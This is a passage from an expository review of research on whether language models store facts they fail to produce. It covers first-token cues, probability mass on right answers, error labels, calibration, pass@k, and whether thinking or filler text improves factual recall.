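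James and Burke's rule offers another check. If the letter only aids retrieval, it should help mainly with stored words, which the recognition test roughly identifies. In English, the correct letter raised production of recognised words from 11.9% to 62.8%, and of unrecognised words from 3.8% to 49.1%. These gains, about 51 and 45 points, are similar enough to resemble the effect of Kozlowski's rhymes more than that of the hidden cues.

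This could mean that much of the effect comes from search, or that the recognition test missed many stored words. Xia and colleagues prefer a version of the second explanation, in which availability comes in degrees and many unrecognised words are partly available. The English data had only 159 cases of unrecognised words, compared with 1,779 of recognised ones, so the gap between the gains is uncertain. The gap was somewhat larger in Chinese, with gains of about 32 and 22 points.

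### The first token of a fact

Sok and colleagues tested facts by writing the start of the answer for the model. Their method, First-Token Cueing, works as follows:

1. The model receives a question after five examples of short answers, and answers by greedy decoding.
2. The researchers split the correct answer into tokens, using the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.
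3. They ask the question again, place the first of those tokens at the start of the model's response, and let the model continue greedily.
4. Another model judges both answers against the reference answer and its accepted alternatives.

The model then continues exactly as if it had chosen that token itself. The cue starts it on a continuation that it could already have produced but that greedy decoding did not select. Unlike the hint in the word experiment, the cue adds no new instruction.

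The tests used 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three collections of English questions. The main results exclude single-token answers, about a tenth of the English questions, because the cue would be the whole answer. Supplying the first token corrected 22% to 33% of the errors in the three weakest models, and 40% to 50% in the other 13. It also made some correct answers wrong, from 4% in the largest Llama model to 37% in the smallest Gemma model, but every model gained at least 3.7 correct answers for each one it lost.

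The cue worked best when the correct first token already ranked among the model's most probable tokens. The next table groups the errors by this rank and averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Errors corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

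When the right token ranked first, the model had already started correctly and gone wrong later, so the cue could change almost nothing. The last row, where the model had ranked more than a thousand tokens above the right one, is the most ambiguous. The cue corrected nearly a third of these errors. The model might have stored those facts but been unable to begin the answers, or the token might have given it enough information to guess.

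The simpler controls don't settle this. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, a plausible wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two models tested, and a general opening such as "Given the question, my answer is" made almost no difference, so the benefit doesn't come from starting the response for the model. But a wrong start makes the right answer very hard to reach even when the model has stored it, and a general opening contains no information about the answer.

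Sok and colleagues ran a more useful check, based on how much each token revealed about the answer. They took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely first tokens, and compared the cue with a procedure that tried each likely token and counted a success if any led to a correct answer. The cue beat this procedure by about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset began with the cued token, by 14 to 16 points when two to five did, and by 10 to 15 points when six to twenty did. With more than twenty, the advantage almost disappeared.

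If the cue worked only by giving the answer away, the tokens that began a single answer should have helped most. However, the count covers only answers in the dataset, so a token shared by five of them may still leave one obvious choice for a particular question, such as the only famous composer whose name starts that way.

### Giving each question the other's cue

Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and swapped their cues to distinguish recognition of the right start from guessing. If the answers to two questions are Paris and London, for example, the model receives each question once with "P" and once with "L". A model that has stored the answer should be more confident when completing the right start than the wrong one, while a model that uses the cue only to guess a city with that first letter should be about equally confident in both cases.

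The researchers paired questions for which the model had not given the right first token a high probability. Both questions in a pair had the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. The main analysis used questions where the model's original probabilities for the right and wrong first tokens differed by a factor of less than about 2.7. The researchers measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a few next tokens have most of the probability. Each token was the right start for one question in the pair and the wrong start for the other. This balances out tokens that have an obvious continuation whatever the question, as "Leon" does in "Leonardo".

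The right and wrong cues changed the models' original answers at similar rates. In Llama-3.1 8B, the right token changed 74% of answers and the wrong token 78%. A changed answer therefore shows little beyond the model's uncertainty. The models' confidence in their continuations was more informative. The four models tested were more confident after the right cue than after the wrong one for 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

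This result can be turned into a rough estimate of how often a model recognised the right start. If it always preferred the right start for a share $s$ of questions, and had no real preference for the rest, then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.667$$

for the model with the highest score, which gives an $s$ of about 33%. For the model with the lowest, it is 20%. The true share could be larger, because stored knowledge need not produce the more confident continuation every time.

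The share could also reflect things other than knowledge of the fact. Two questions may both ask for a person, but one for a French composer and the other for an American actor. A model that knows many French composers but not who wrote this piece may complete the start of a composer's name more confidently than the start of an actor's. Matching the original probabilities removes some of this advantage, because an unsuitable start is usually improbable to begin with. When the researchers matched Llama-3.1 8B's questions by narrower types, such as cities instead of places, the preference fell only slightly, from 72.2% to 68.8% on a measure that combined both questions in a pair. But even a type like "city" is much broader than what a question may ask for, such as a city that has hosted the Olympics.

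Neither team tested the cue on events after the models' training ended, which would have shown how often a first token leads to a lucky guess. Sok and colleagues offer other evidence that the knowledge is stored. The two Llama models they checked could also answer most of the questions the cue had helped them get right when they made repeated attempts at reasoning without it.

Recognising a good first character is also easier than finding one. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B complete an answer from every possible first letter or digit. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of questions, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. On questions where the model had started with the wrong character, its confidence was higher after the right character than after a typical alternative 83% of the time, but higher than after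 its own wrong character only 40% of the time.

### Why a letter failed on capitals, products and elements

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results for facts. Xia and colleagues ran their letter test on 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. Four models produced 303 failures in which they recognised the answer but could not give it. Supplying the correct first letter or digit fixed six of these failures (2.0%), and supplying a wrong one fixed four. With English words, the correct letter fixed about 63% of such failures. Xia and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to words, but in the other study a single token corrected nearly half of the factual errors for most models.

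The length of the cue explains part of the difference. The first token of an English answer averages three to four characters, and only 20% to 31% of these tokens are a single character. Longer tokens also help more. In the largest Qwen model, the cue raised exact-match accuracy on English questions by 8 points when it was one character long and by 17 when it was four or more. In Russian, where 88% of that model's first tokens were a single character, the cue raised accuracy by less than 4 points.

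But a single character can still help with facts. When Sok and colleagues restricted Llama-3.1 8B to first tokens that began with the right character, its exact-match accuracy on all the English questions rose from 50.0% to 60.5%. The full first token raised it to 64.9%, so the character alone provided about 70% of the gain. When they instead inserted the letter as a separate token, accuracy fell, because the model tended to treat it as the start of a different name. Given a bare "G" for George Carlin, it wrote "Gore Vidal".

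The kinds of items probably explain more. The models failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 items, which is close to the number of multiplication items (90), and the count hardly changed between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. If the failures were mostly on capitals and elements, the larger model would probably have failed on fewer. The paper doesn't break down the failures, but they may be mostly arithmetic.

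Supplying the first digit helps little with multiplication. The product of 47 and 83 is 3,901, and a model told that it begins with 3 still has a thousand four-digit numbers to choose from. The model could probably have estimated that digit anyway, since 50 times 80 is 4,000. Xia and colleagues note that a model can calculate a product from the question, so a failure need not involve a stored answer.

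The experiments also selected errors differently. The word experiment kept only items that a model had missed 21 times, while the fact experiment counted a single wrong greedy answer, which the model might have corrected on another attempt. That should make the factual errors easier to fix. It cannot explain the 2.0%, because the English words went through the same 21 attempts and the letter still helped greatly with them. If most of the 303 failures are on multiplication questions, the result shows that a first digit does not help with arithmetic, but not how well a first letter would help with the name of a composer, a bassist or a band.

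## Wrong answers given while the right one still has probability

A first-token cue gives the model information that the question did not contain. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the question unchanged and reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If the right answer had a large share of the probability when the model gave a wrong one, the model may have stored the fact and narrowly failed to produce it. But a model that is guessing also spreads its probability over plausible answers, and one of them may be right.

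### One answer, several spellings

Language models assign probabilities to strings of text, and most answers can be written in more than one way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this causes problems in multiple-choice tests. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because people rarely write "U.S. of A."

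To fix this, they divided the probability of each option $a$ after the question $q$ by its probability after a neutral opening $d$, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)}$$

This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on an easier set from 74% to 63%. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing spellings cannot change the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the unlisted strings total 0.1, the second option would still lose even if it received the whole 0.1.

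Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so a model can start on a wrong answer when the right answer's probability is split among several first tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model's probabilities for the first token were as follows.

| First token | Probability |
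|---|---|
| "Mos", which begins a competing answer | 0.312 |
| "Saint" | 0.244 |
| "C" | 0.131 |
| "St" | 0.115 |
| Other tokens that could begin the right answer | 0.011 |

The tokens that could begin the right answer have a total probability of 0.501, compared with 0.312 for "Mos". But each of them is less probable than "Mos", so greedy decoding gives a wrong answer. Sampling would start with one of them about half the time.

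Yeom and colleagues measure this total for every question. If $S$ is the set of first tokens that could begin the right answer, then

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid q)$$

They built $S$ from the dataset's accepted answers, each with and without a leading space and in several capitalisations, which usually gave 12 to 20 tokens. They called a wrong answer a *commitment failure* if $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2.

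### How often it happens

The team asked models from the Qwen and Llama families 3,000 questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Between 16% and 47% of the instruction-tuned models' wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table shows six of the nine models. Its last column counts only the commitment failures in which the model's first token could not have begun the right answer.

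| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The 0.2 threshold is arbitrary, but the share also rose with size at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The share can be high without instruction tuning, as the base versions of the two largest models reached 42% (Qwen) and 40% (Llama). How base and instruction-tuned models compare depends on the threshold. At 0.4, those two base models fell to 27% and 20%, while the instruction-tuned versions stayed at 36% and 37%. Among the smaller base models, Llama's shares were 18% to 27%. Qwen's were often close to zero, but those models tended to begin with a blank line,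 so their first token is weak evidence of their answer.

In Yeom and colleagues' counts, larger models fail less often on what they know, although the researchers conclude that these models "misfire more often on what they know". The smallest Llama model gave the right answer a $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2 on 804 questions and got 401 of them wrong, or 50%. The largest did so on 2,068 questions and got 780 wrong, or 38%. In the Qwen models the failure rate fell from 69% to 43%. Commitment failures make up a larger share of the large models' errors because other errors became rarer, much as recall failures grew as a share of the Gemma models' errors in WikiProfile.

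### When the first token is shared

In about four-fifths of the commitment failures, the first token fitted the right answer but the rest did not. For example, a model wrote "Adam Levine" when the right answer was "Adam Smith". $P_{\text{mass}}$ counts the probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith, even if the model produced that token as the start of "Adam Levine".

Yeom and colleagues prove a bound on how far this can mislead. Suppose that the model implicitly chooses among $K$ candidate answers before it writes anything, and let $B$ be the probability that it chooses the right one. Then

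$$|P_{\text{mass}} - B| \ \leq\ (1 - \gamma) + (K - 1)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that a model's first token is in $S$ when it is going to give the right answer, and $\epsilon$ is the highest such chance for any other answer. If another answer's first token is also "Adam", $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't limit the difference.

Results for Qwen3.5 9B suggest that the problem is serious. On 840 questions, tokens that could begin the right answer held at least 80% of the probability, but the model got about 31% of these questions wrong. If $P_{\text{mass}}$ measured belief in the right answer, errors should have been much rarer.

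Agreement on the first two tokens would be better evidence, and in the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% and 83% of the diverging answers matched on both. Yeom and colleagues give the example of "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington". But they marked an answer wrong only if it did not contain any accepted answer, so this one would have counted as right because it contains "George Washington". The example therefore cannot show what these cases were like. Some may have been right answers in a form that the dataset did not list.

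The stricter group, in which the model was wrong from the first token, avoids most of these difficulties and makes up 2.9% to 10.2% of the instruction-tuned models' errors. Even in this group, some of the probability of "Saint" may come from answers that name other saints, so these figures are not a count of stored facts either.

Few of these errors in large models arise because the right answer's probability is split among several spellings. In the typical case for the two largest instruction-tuned models, one spelling held at least 99% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token was 1.45 times (Llama) or 1.65 times (Qwen) as likely as all the right tokens together. When Yeom and colleagues grouped spellings of the same answer and chose the likeliest group, they corrected only 2.4% of Llama's cases (about four answers out of 3,000 questions) and 1.8% of Qwen's (about two). In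 the base versions, where the probability was more often split, grouping corrected 5.7% of Llama's cases and 6.7% of Qwen's.

This also undermines the paper's main comparison. In Qwen3.5 9B, the most likely spelling of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 when the model was wrong from the first token and 0.78 when it was right. An appendix reports nearly the same totals for all spellings combined, about 0.26 and 0.79. The right answer therefore had less probability overall in the failures, whereas the abstract attributes such differences to how probability is spread over spellings.

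### Probability that comes from guessing

A right answer can pass the 0.2 threshold even if the model hasn't stored the fact. Suppose a model has never learned which of four cities hosted an event and gives each a probability of 0.25. It will pick the wrong city most of the time, and each error will count as a commitment failure.

Even a well-calibrated model is expected to give some wrong answers while the right one still has probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They found that base models are generally well calibrated when they answer without reasoning first, meaning that if 70% of the samples agree on an answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases that answer is wrong, and the right one may well be among the less frequent samples.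 We cannot tell from calibration alone whether those samples come from a weak memory or a sensible guess.

Their method would also solve the "Adam" problem, because it groups complete answers. Yeom and colleagues did not use it or test any control facts. Without such controls, the 16% to 47% is best read as the share of errors in which the model leaned towards a string that could begin the right answer, not the share in which it knew the answer.

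### Errors about facts the model can produce

A more direct way to show that a fact is stored is to find another prompt that makes the model produce it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built their labels on this. They gave Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question after three examples of questions and answers, and collected one greedy answer and five sampled ones. The labels then worked as follows:

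- If all six answers were wrong, they labelled the error HK−, meaning a hallucination without knowledge.
- If all six were right, they asked again with a changed prompt. A wrong answer to this prompt was HK+, a hallucination despite knowledge.
- They left out questions with mixed results.

Some of the changed prompts were mild, such as an instruction to be accurate. Others were more disruptive, such as one that told the model to play Bob, a weaker student who only needs to pass a test, and one that put three false answers before the question. The models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong, most often after the false answers. Even the request for accuracy produced errors. For example, Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific when told to rely entirely on facts. The changed prompts also differed in the number of examples, so the added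 wording may not have caused every error.

HK+ is strong evidence of recall failure, because a model is unlikely to guess right six times on most of these questions. HK− is weak evidence of ignorance, because the sampling favored answers that were already likely. Simhi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results. If a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.1, the wrong answer goes from 6 times as likely as the right one to 36 times, and five samples will probably miss the right answer. The HK− group can therefore include facts that the model has stored but seldom produces, and a first-token cue might recover some of them.

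Adding an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but only 1% to 3% of the HK− errors. Simhi and colleagues recommend better prompting or changes to the model's internal computation for HK+ errors, and an outside source or declining to answer for HK− errors. The advice is sensible, but part of the difference follows from how the groups were defined. The model could answer every HK+ question under an ordinary prompt, so the instruction only had to undo the effect of the changed prompt.

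### Whether internal states separate the two kinds

Simhi and colleagues also trained linear probes to sort answers into HK+, HK− and correct. The probes were right about 50% of the time with most of the prompts and 60% to 70% of the time with the false-answer prompts, compared with 33% by chance. The internal states therefore carry some information about the type of error, but too little to classify a single answer reliably.

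The follow-up *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested the labels by steering the models. The researchers averaged the internal states behind correct answers and those behind wrong ones, then added the difference to the model's internal states as it answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the HK+ errors on TriviaQA and 5% to 7% of the HK− errors. They added the same difference for every question, so it could hardly have supplied each missing fact. Simhi and colleagues argue that steering can work only if the model has stored the fact. By that reasoning, the model had also stored the facts behind some of the corrected HK− errors, unless it guessed well when steered.

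In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a reason probes struggle. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has stored a strong link between the two names. It then recalls something about Obama in much the same way as when it answers correctly. Cheang and colleagues looked for such errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction more than it changed correct answers on average, they classed the error as driven by an association.

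For Llama-3-8B, probes separated errors driven by an association from correct answers with scores of only 0.58 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the other errors, the scores were 0.91 to 0.93. Training the model to decline also worked less well for association errors. After training on questions that led to association errors, the model declined only 33% of unseen questions of that kind, compared with 82% when it was trained and tested on questions that led to the other errors.

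These categories do not match HK+ and HK−. The model that places Obama's birth in Chicago may also have stored Honolulu, or it may have stored only the link to Chicago. A probe that detects recall can show that the model retrieved something about Obama, but not necessarily his birthplace.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found many cases in which a model had stored the right answer but gave a wrong one with high certainty. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, asked them again in a changed setting, and measured its certainty when it got them wrong. One setting was a child's request for help with a school project.

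The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and how much sampled answers differed in meaning. For each measure, it set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. Some errors will pass any threshold that doesn't separate the two groups perfectly, and for Mistral the threshold was a probability of only about 0.5, so "certain" overstates the model's confidence in the weakest cases.

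The confident errors were more consistent across settings than chance would predict. On TriviaQA, Mistral's confident errors in two settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that make a model decline when it is uncertain missed many of these errors. *HACK* found that 9% to 43% of errors about known facts were confident, and that probes detected more of them than either certainty measures or prompts did.

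Exact matching had marked synonyms and other variants of right answers as wrong, so the 2025 study applied strict filters that removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. Yeom and colleagues' looser matching may have missed similar cases.

A low probability for the right answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because a confident error can also cause it. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.9, all other first tokens share the remaining 0.1. Unless the right answer begins with the same token, its $P_{\text{mass}}$ cannot reach 0.2, even though the model produced that answer six times under another prompt.

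### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning makes such errors more confident. About 20% of the errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral's base version and at least 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version. Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern in errors that were wrong from the first token. In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In most base models, it stayed near 0.3 at every size.

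*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer models on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, widened the gap by another 2.7 points. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer proposed by a user.

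Not all kinds of instruction tuning have this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained only to imitate good responses stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version that then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses became clearly overconfident. Their explanation is that imitation training, like pretraining, penalises a model for putting too much probability on a wrong answer, whereas preference training has no such built-in penalty.

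A right answer can lose nearly all its probability in the finished model without the fact having been erased, and later training can also move probability back to right answers. If the developer has released the base version, its probabilities are better evidence of what the model has stored than the finished model's.

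## Repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning

People who can recall no more of a list often remember further items when they try again later, even without studying it again. Psychologists call this *reminiscence*. People also forget items between attempts, and when they gain more than they lose, the result is called *hypermnesia*. Similarly, a language model may answer a question correctly after failing on several other attempts, or only when it generates reasoning before answering. For both people and models, some of the extra right answers may be lucky guesses.

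### Later attempts in people

Erdelyi and Becker found in 1974 that recall rose over repeated tests for pictures but not for words. *Effects of Visual Imagery Ability on Hypermnesia for Pictures and Words* takes this contrast as a sign that mental imagery plays a part. Later studies found that recall of words rose too. The rise is usually small, at two to five percentage points, according to Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026) in *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*.

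Someone who becomes more willing to guess on later tests will write down more items, and a few of them will be right. Erdelyi and Becker therefore made everyone give the same number of answers every time. *Evaluating Hypnotic Memory Enhancement (Hypermnesia and Reminiscence) Using Multitrial Forced Recall* (Dinges, Whitehouse and colleagues, 1992) used the same method with 48 students, who saw 40 line drawings and then had to fill 40 blank lines, guessing once they could remember no more. They recalled 52% of the drawings straight away and 38% a week later, then improved reliably over six further tests. Hypnosis did not add to the gain. In a second experiment, it led easily hypnotised people to add wrong items but no extra right ones.

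Guessing therefore cannot explain the whole effect. Roediger, Srinivas and Waddill (1989) also note in *How Much Does Guessing Influence Recall?* that large changes in people's willingness to guess had only small effects on how much they recalled, though the effects were larger after a week.

The gain may come from having more time. Roediger and Thorpe, in *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia*, found that people who took three short tests recalled no more distinct items than people who took one test of the same total length. Hirsch and colleagues favour two other explanations, namely practice at retrieval and each newly recalled item serving as a cue for others.

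A model cannot build on earlier attempts in this way if each one takes place in a fresh conversation. Its tenth attempt is no more likely to be right than its first, though the chance that at least one attempt has been right can grow. Within a single attempt, however, everything the model has already written can act as a cue for what follows, and thinking adds to that text.

### What pass@k counts

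Researchers measure repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each sample has a chance $p$ of being right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw a larger number of samples, $n$, and count the right ones, $c$. They then calculate how often a random selection of $k$ of those samples would include a right one:

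$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, averaged over the samples. At higher values of $k$, pass@k gives full credit for a single right answer among many wrong ones, so guessing can raise the score a lot. The next table shows this effect for a model that has not stored the fact and picks at random from a set of plausible answers.

| Plausible answers | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@100 |
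|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 28% | 87% |
| 365 (a birthday) | 0.3% | 4% | 24% |

A change in how a model guesses can also raise pass@k without changing what it can recall. Suppose a model has no stored knowledge of the answers but has 50 plausible candidates for each question, one of them correct. Without thinking, it gives the same candidate in every sample, so it is right on 2% of questions however many samples are drawn. With thinking, it picks one of the 50 at random for each sample. Its accuracy on a single sample is still 2%, but its pass@100 rises to 87%.

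### The same models with thinking on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all from 2025. These models can run with thinking on or off, so both modes draw on the same stored knowledge. Each model answered 2,000 closed-book questions up to 100 times in each mode. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult factual questions, and half from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

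Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. The researchers conclude that thinking brings out right answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. They suggest that it helps expose the kind of knowledge found in an earlier experiment, *Inside-Out*, where a model ranked some right answers first but never produced them in 1,000 samples.

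It is not obvious why thinking should help with such questions, since recalling who wrote a book does not take several steps the way a sum does. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. The rest, which are labeled as needing several steps or reasoning, did not clearly benefit more from thinking, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the data were compatible with no benefit on that group. The group was small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but breaking questions into parts cannot be the main source of the gains.

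Guessing is harder to rule out. The EntityQuestions templates are the same four that *Inside-Out* used because their answers are hard to guess. But a book's title alone may suggest a language, a period and a genre. If that leaves 50 candidate authors, a hundred varied guesses will usually include the right one. The study had no control facts to show how often this happens.

Ordinary accuracy also rose, which is better evidence because guessing more widely would not raise it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

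An answer classed as "unreachable" may still have some probability, because the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. For the Gemini models, it kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.96 and the right one 0.03, the right one will never appear. Qwen3-32B had a cutoff of 95% with thinking and 80% without, following its developers' advice. Some of its right answers may have been missing without thinking only because the stricter cutoff removed them. The Gemini models had the same settings in both modes and still improved with thinking.

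Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect in a single number, $\Omega$, which averages the relative improvement over all values of $k$ up to 100 and gives each value a weight of $k$:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1 \right)$$

Here $A_k$ is pass@k with thinking on, $B_k$ is pass@k with thinking off, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights. About three-quarters of the weight falls on values of $k$ above 50, where lucky guesses count most. $\Omega$ was higher for weaker models, which the researchers take to mean that these models have more hidden knowledge for thinking to bring out. But a relative measure favours weak models anyway, since a ten-point gain counts twice as much from 20% as from 40%.

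### Filler text

Thinking may help whatever the model writes, because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again.

With this meaningless text, the model answered 26.2% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, up from 20.6% without thinking. On EntityQuestions it reached 55.4%, up from 45.7%. The model might just work better with thinking switched on, perhaps because it had more training in that mode, so the researchers also tried a single copy of the sentence. The longer filler did consistently better, showing that length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, gains stopped at about 2,048 tokens, and longer filler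 made the results worse.

At every $k$, filler did worse than real thinking, but for a single answer it came close. Real thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on the other set, excluding 25 and 39 questions respectively. Even if the model had answered all the excluded questions correctly, filler would still account for about three-fifths of the accuracy gain on SimpleQA-Verified and three-quarters on the other set. Much of the gain from thinking on a single answer therefore seems not to depend on the content of the thinking.

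If a model answers more accurately with filler, that is good evidence for recall, because filler supplies no new facts and no written steps from which to work out an answer. It is not conclusive, since the model could use the extra computation to combine several stored facts internally or to choose better among its guesses.

The published example shows how hard it is to tell recall from guessing. When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without thinking. It gave the correct year, 2018, with either real thinking or long filler, but was wrong when the filler sentence appeared only once. The model may have recalled the date, but its first answer was only a year off, so a small change in its guess could also explain the correct answer.

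### Related facts as cues

The other explanation is that generating related facts helps the model recall the answer. Its thinking on these questions often listed facts on the same topic and seldom contained a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues call the effect *factual priming* and compare it to how thinking of one concept makes it easier for people to recall related ones.

They tested it in several steps:

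1. Another model extracted the facts from each piece of thinking.
2. It removed any that only repeated the question.
3. It also removed any that presented either the correct answer or the model's own final answer as the answer to the question.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again, either with thinking off and the remaining facts in its prompt, or with the facts in place of its thinking.
5. For comparison, it did the same with filler as long as the list of facts.

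The facts worked clearly better than the filler in both versions and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the facts worked as well as the full thinking and used far less text.

A list of facts could still mention the right answer in another context, and the model would then partly be recognizing the answer rather than recalling it. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than filler.

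Another weakness of the comparison is that the filler was the same sentence every time, while the facts came from different reasoning traces and so varied from sample to sample. Varied prompts tend to produce varied answers, which alone can raise pass@k. Giving the model equally varied facts about another subject would show how much of the gain comes from this variation.

In the published example, the model was asked who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without thinking, it named Jitari Malla. Its thinking listed all ten kings, and the filter removed the tenth. Given the first nine, the model correctly answered Birendra, but given filler instead, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped the model recall the name. It is also possible that the model never stored Birendra as "the tenth king", only who followed whom, and found the tenth by going through the kings in order. In that case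 it inferred the answer from other facts, even though the question looks like a single step.

### False facts along the way

Since the model writes its own reminders, some will be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning traces, and confirmed 20 of its verdicts by hand. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

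Obscure subjects could explain much of this, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples that contained false facts and ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other. They took a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts are associated with false answers even when questions are equally hard.

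A slope below 1 can also come from chance variation in the rate on the horizontal axis. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and false facts made no difference, an ordinary regression line based on $m$ clean samples per question would have an expected slope of

$$\frac{m}{m+2}$$

With ten samples, the expected slope is 0.83. Many questions will have had more than ten, which brings it closer to 1, so chance may not explain the whole result. The average difference between the two rates would be a better measure.

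Even a real difference within questions would not prove that the false fact caused the false answer, because an early mistake in a sample may lead to both. In a simulation, keeping only samples whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. That selection relied on web search, so the gain does not show that the model could have chosen the better samples itself.

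### Thinking about encoded and unencoded facts

If thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has stored, it should do little for facts it has not stored. WikiProfile can be used to test this because Calderon and colleagues first sorted its facts by whether the model could supply them when given the Wikipedia text that originally preceded them. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded by this test but not directly known. For facts that were not encoded, they report 5% to 15% in one place and 5% to 20% in another, and the published shares for each model support the wider range. The next table gives rates calculated from those shares.

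| Model | Encoded facts recovered by thinking | Unencoded facts recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 16% |
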